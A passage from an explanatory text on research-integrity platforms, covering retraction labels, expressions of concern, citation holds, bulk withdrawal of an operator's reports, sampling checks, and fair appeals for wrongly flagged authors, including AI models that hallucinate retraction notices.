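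Labels should be part of the title and of the data that programs download. The bixonimania trial now has "Withdrawn" at the start of its title and a statement of the reason. A label can also warn readers before an investigation ends. Publishers use expressions of concern when they have doubts but not enough evidence to retract, and these make up 27.3% of SAGE's entries in the Retraction Watch database. Retraction Watch's *Journal issues 55 expressions of concern at once* describes a case at Cureus, where a listed author had denied writing papers in the journal and the university involved hadn't responded.

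Traxia's staleness formula would flag every paper that cites a labelled paper. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, it would flag 218,561 papers, of which journals retracted only 683 (0.3%) over the next 33 months. This was nearly nine times the rate for other papers, so the flag is a useful reason to recheck a paper but very weak evidence against it.

Leaving new entries out of citation counts until someone checks them stops a false paper from earning credit in the meantime. Clarivate does something similar to whole journals when it puts them on hold in its citation index, Web of Science. According to *Cureus is a very strange journal* (Ernst, 2026), it did this to Cureus over quality concerns and later removed the journal. But a hold on citation counts wouldn't have stopped bixonimania, because chatbots were repeating it months before a paper in Cureus cited it. The platform would also have to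 keep unchecked entries out of the feeds that search engines and AI systems use, which would make honest new work harder to find.

Bulk withdrawal may be the only practical remedy if an operator has filed hundreds of fabricated reports, but it can also remove papers in which nobody has found a fault. In 2025 a journal retracted a case report about a displaced heart, along with five other case studies by the same author. The author admitted that the heart case was fake but stood by the other five, Retraction Watch (2025) reports. In an email that Retraction Watch published, the journal gave reasons such as affiliations it couldn't confirm and incomplete submission details, which are good grounds for suspicion but aren't errors in the five papers.

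Before withdrawing all of an operator's reports, a platform could check a random sample. If it checks 50 of 400 reports and all 50 hold up, probably fewer than 6% of the 400 are bad, and withdrawing them all would do more harm than good. The platform can also be more precise if it knows what each filing used. If 60 of Petrel's 400 district papers relied on one badly calibrated sensor, for example, it could withdraw only those 60.

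### Appealing a false accusation

AI systems can also wrongly flag honest authors' work. Thelwall's models sometimes labelled a sound article as retracted and even generated a detailed fake notice. With titles and abstracts alone, this happened in about 0.06% of usable answers. Retractions are also rare, at roughly one paper in 1,000 for the ten publishers that Oppenlaender studied. If the same models screened 100,000 papers, they would correctly flag about 15 of the 100 retracted ones and wrongly flag about 57 others. Platforms should therefore look up retractions in a database and never rely on a model's memory.

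A fair appeal starts with telling the operator exactly which reference, number or run is in dispute. Petrel's laboratory could then send a copy of the cited thesis or the original log of the run. The log is much better evidence if the platform stored its fingerprint at the time of filing.

Other defences depend on different records. An operator who says somebody stole its key needs a history of when and from where the key was used. A co-author who never agreed to be listed needs the platform to have asked every author for confirmation. CERN Courier quotes Sigurðsson as saying outsiders have added entire collaborations to papers without the collaborations' knowledge.

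Someone other than the original moderator should decide an appeal and explain the decision. When arXiv decides an appeal over a declined paper, it gives no feedback and its decision is final. This saves volunteers' time, but an honest author has to guess what to fix. While an appeal is pending, a "disputed" label and a hold on counts do less damage than a withdrawal and are easier to reverse.

Journals rarely reverse a retraction. Oppenlaender counts 98 reinstatements, about one for every 470 retractions, and 86 of the 98 were at Elsevier. Reinstatements may be rare because most retractions are justified or because wronged authors give up, and the count doesn't show which. Journals sometimes reconsider before retracting, as in Retraction Watch's *After saying it would retract an article, Cureus changed its mind*.

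When an author wins an appeal, every index that copied the accusation also has to copy the reversal. Journals have the same problem when they retract a paper. The platform can send the reversal to every index only if it kept a list of those that copied the accusation.
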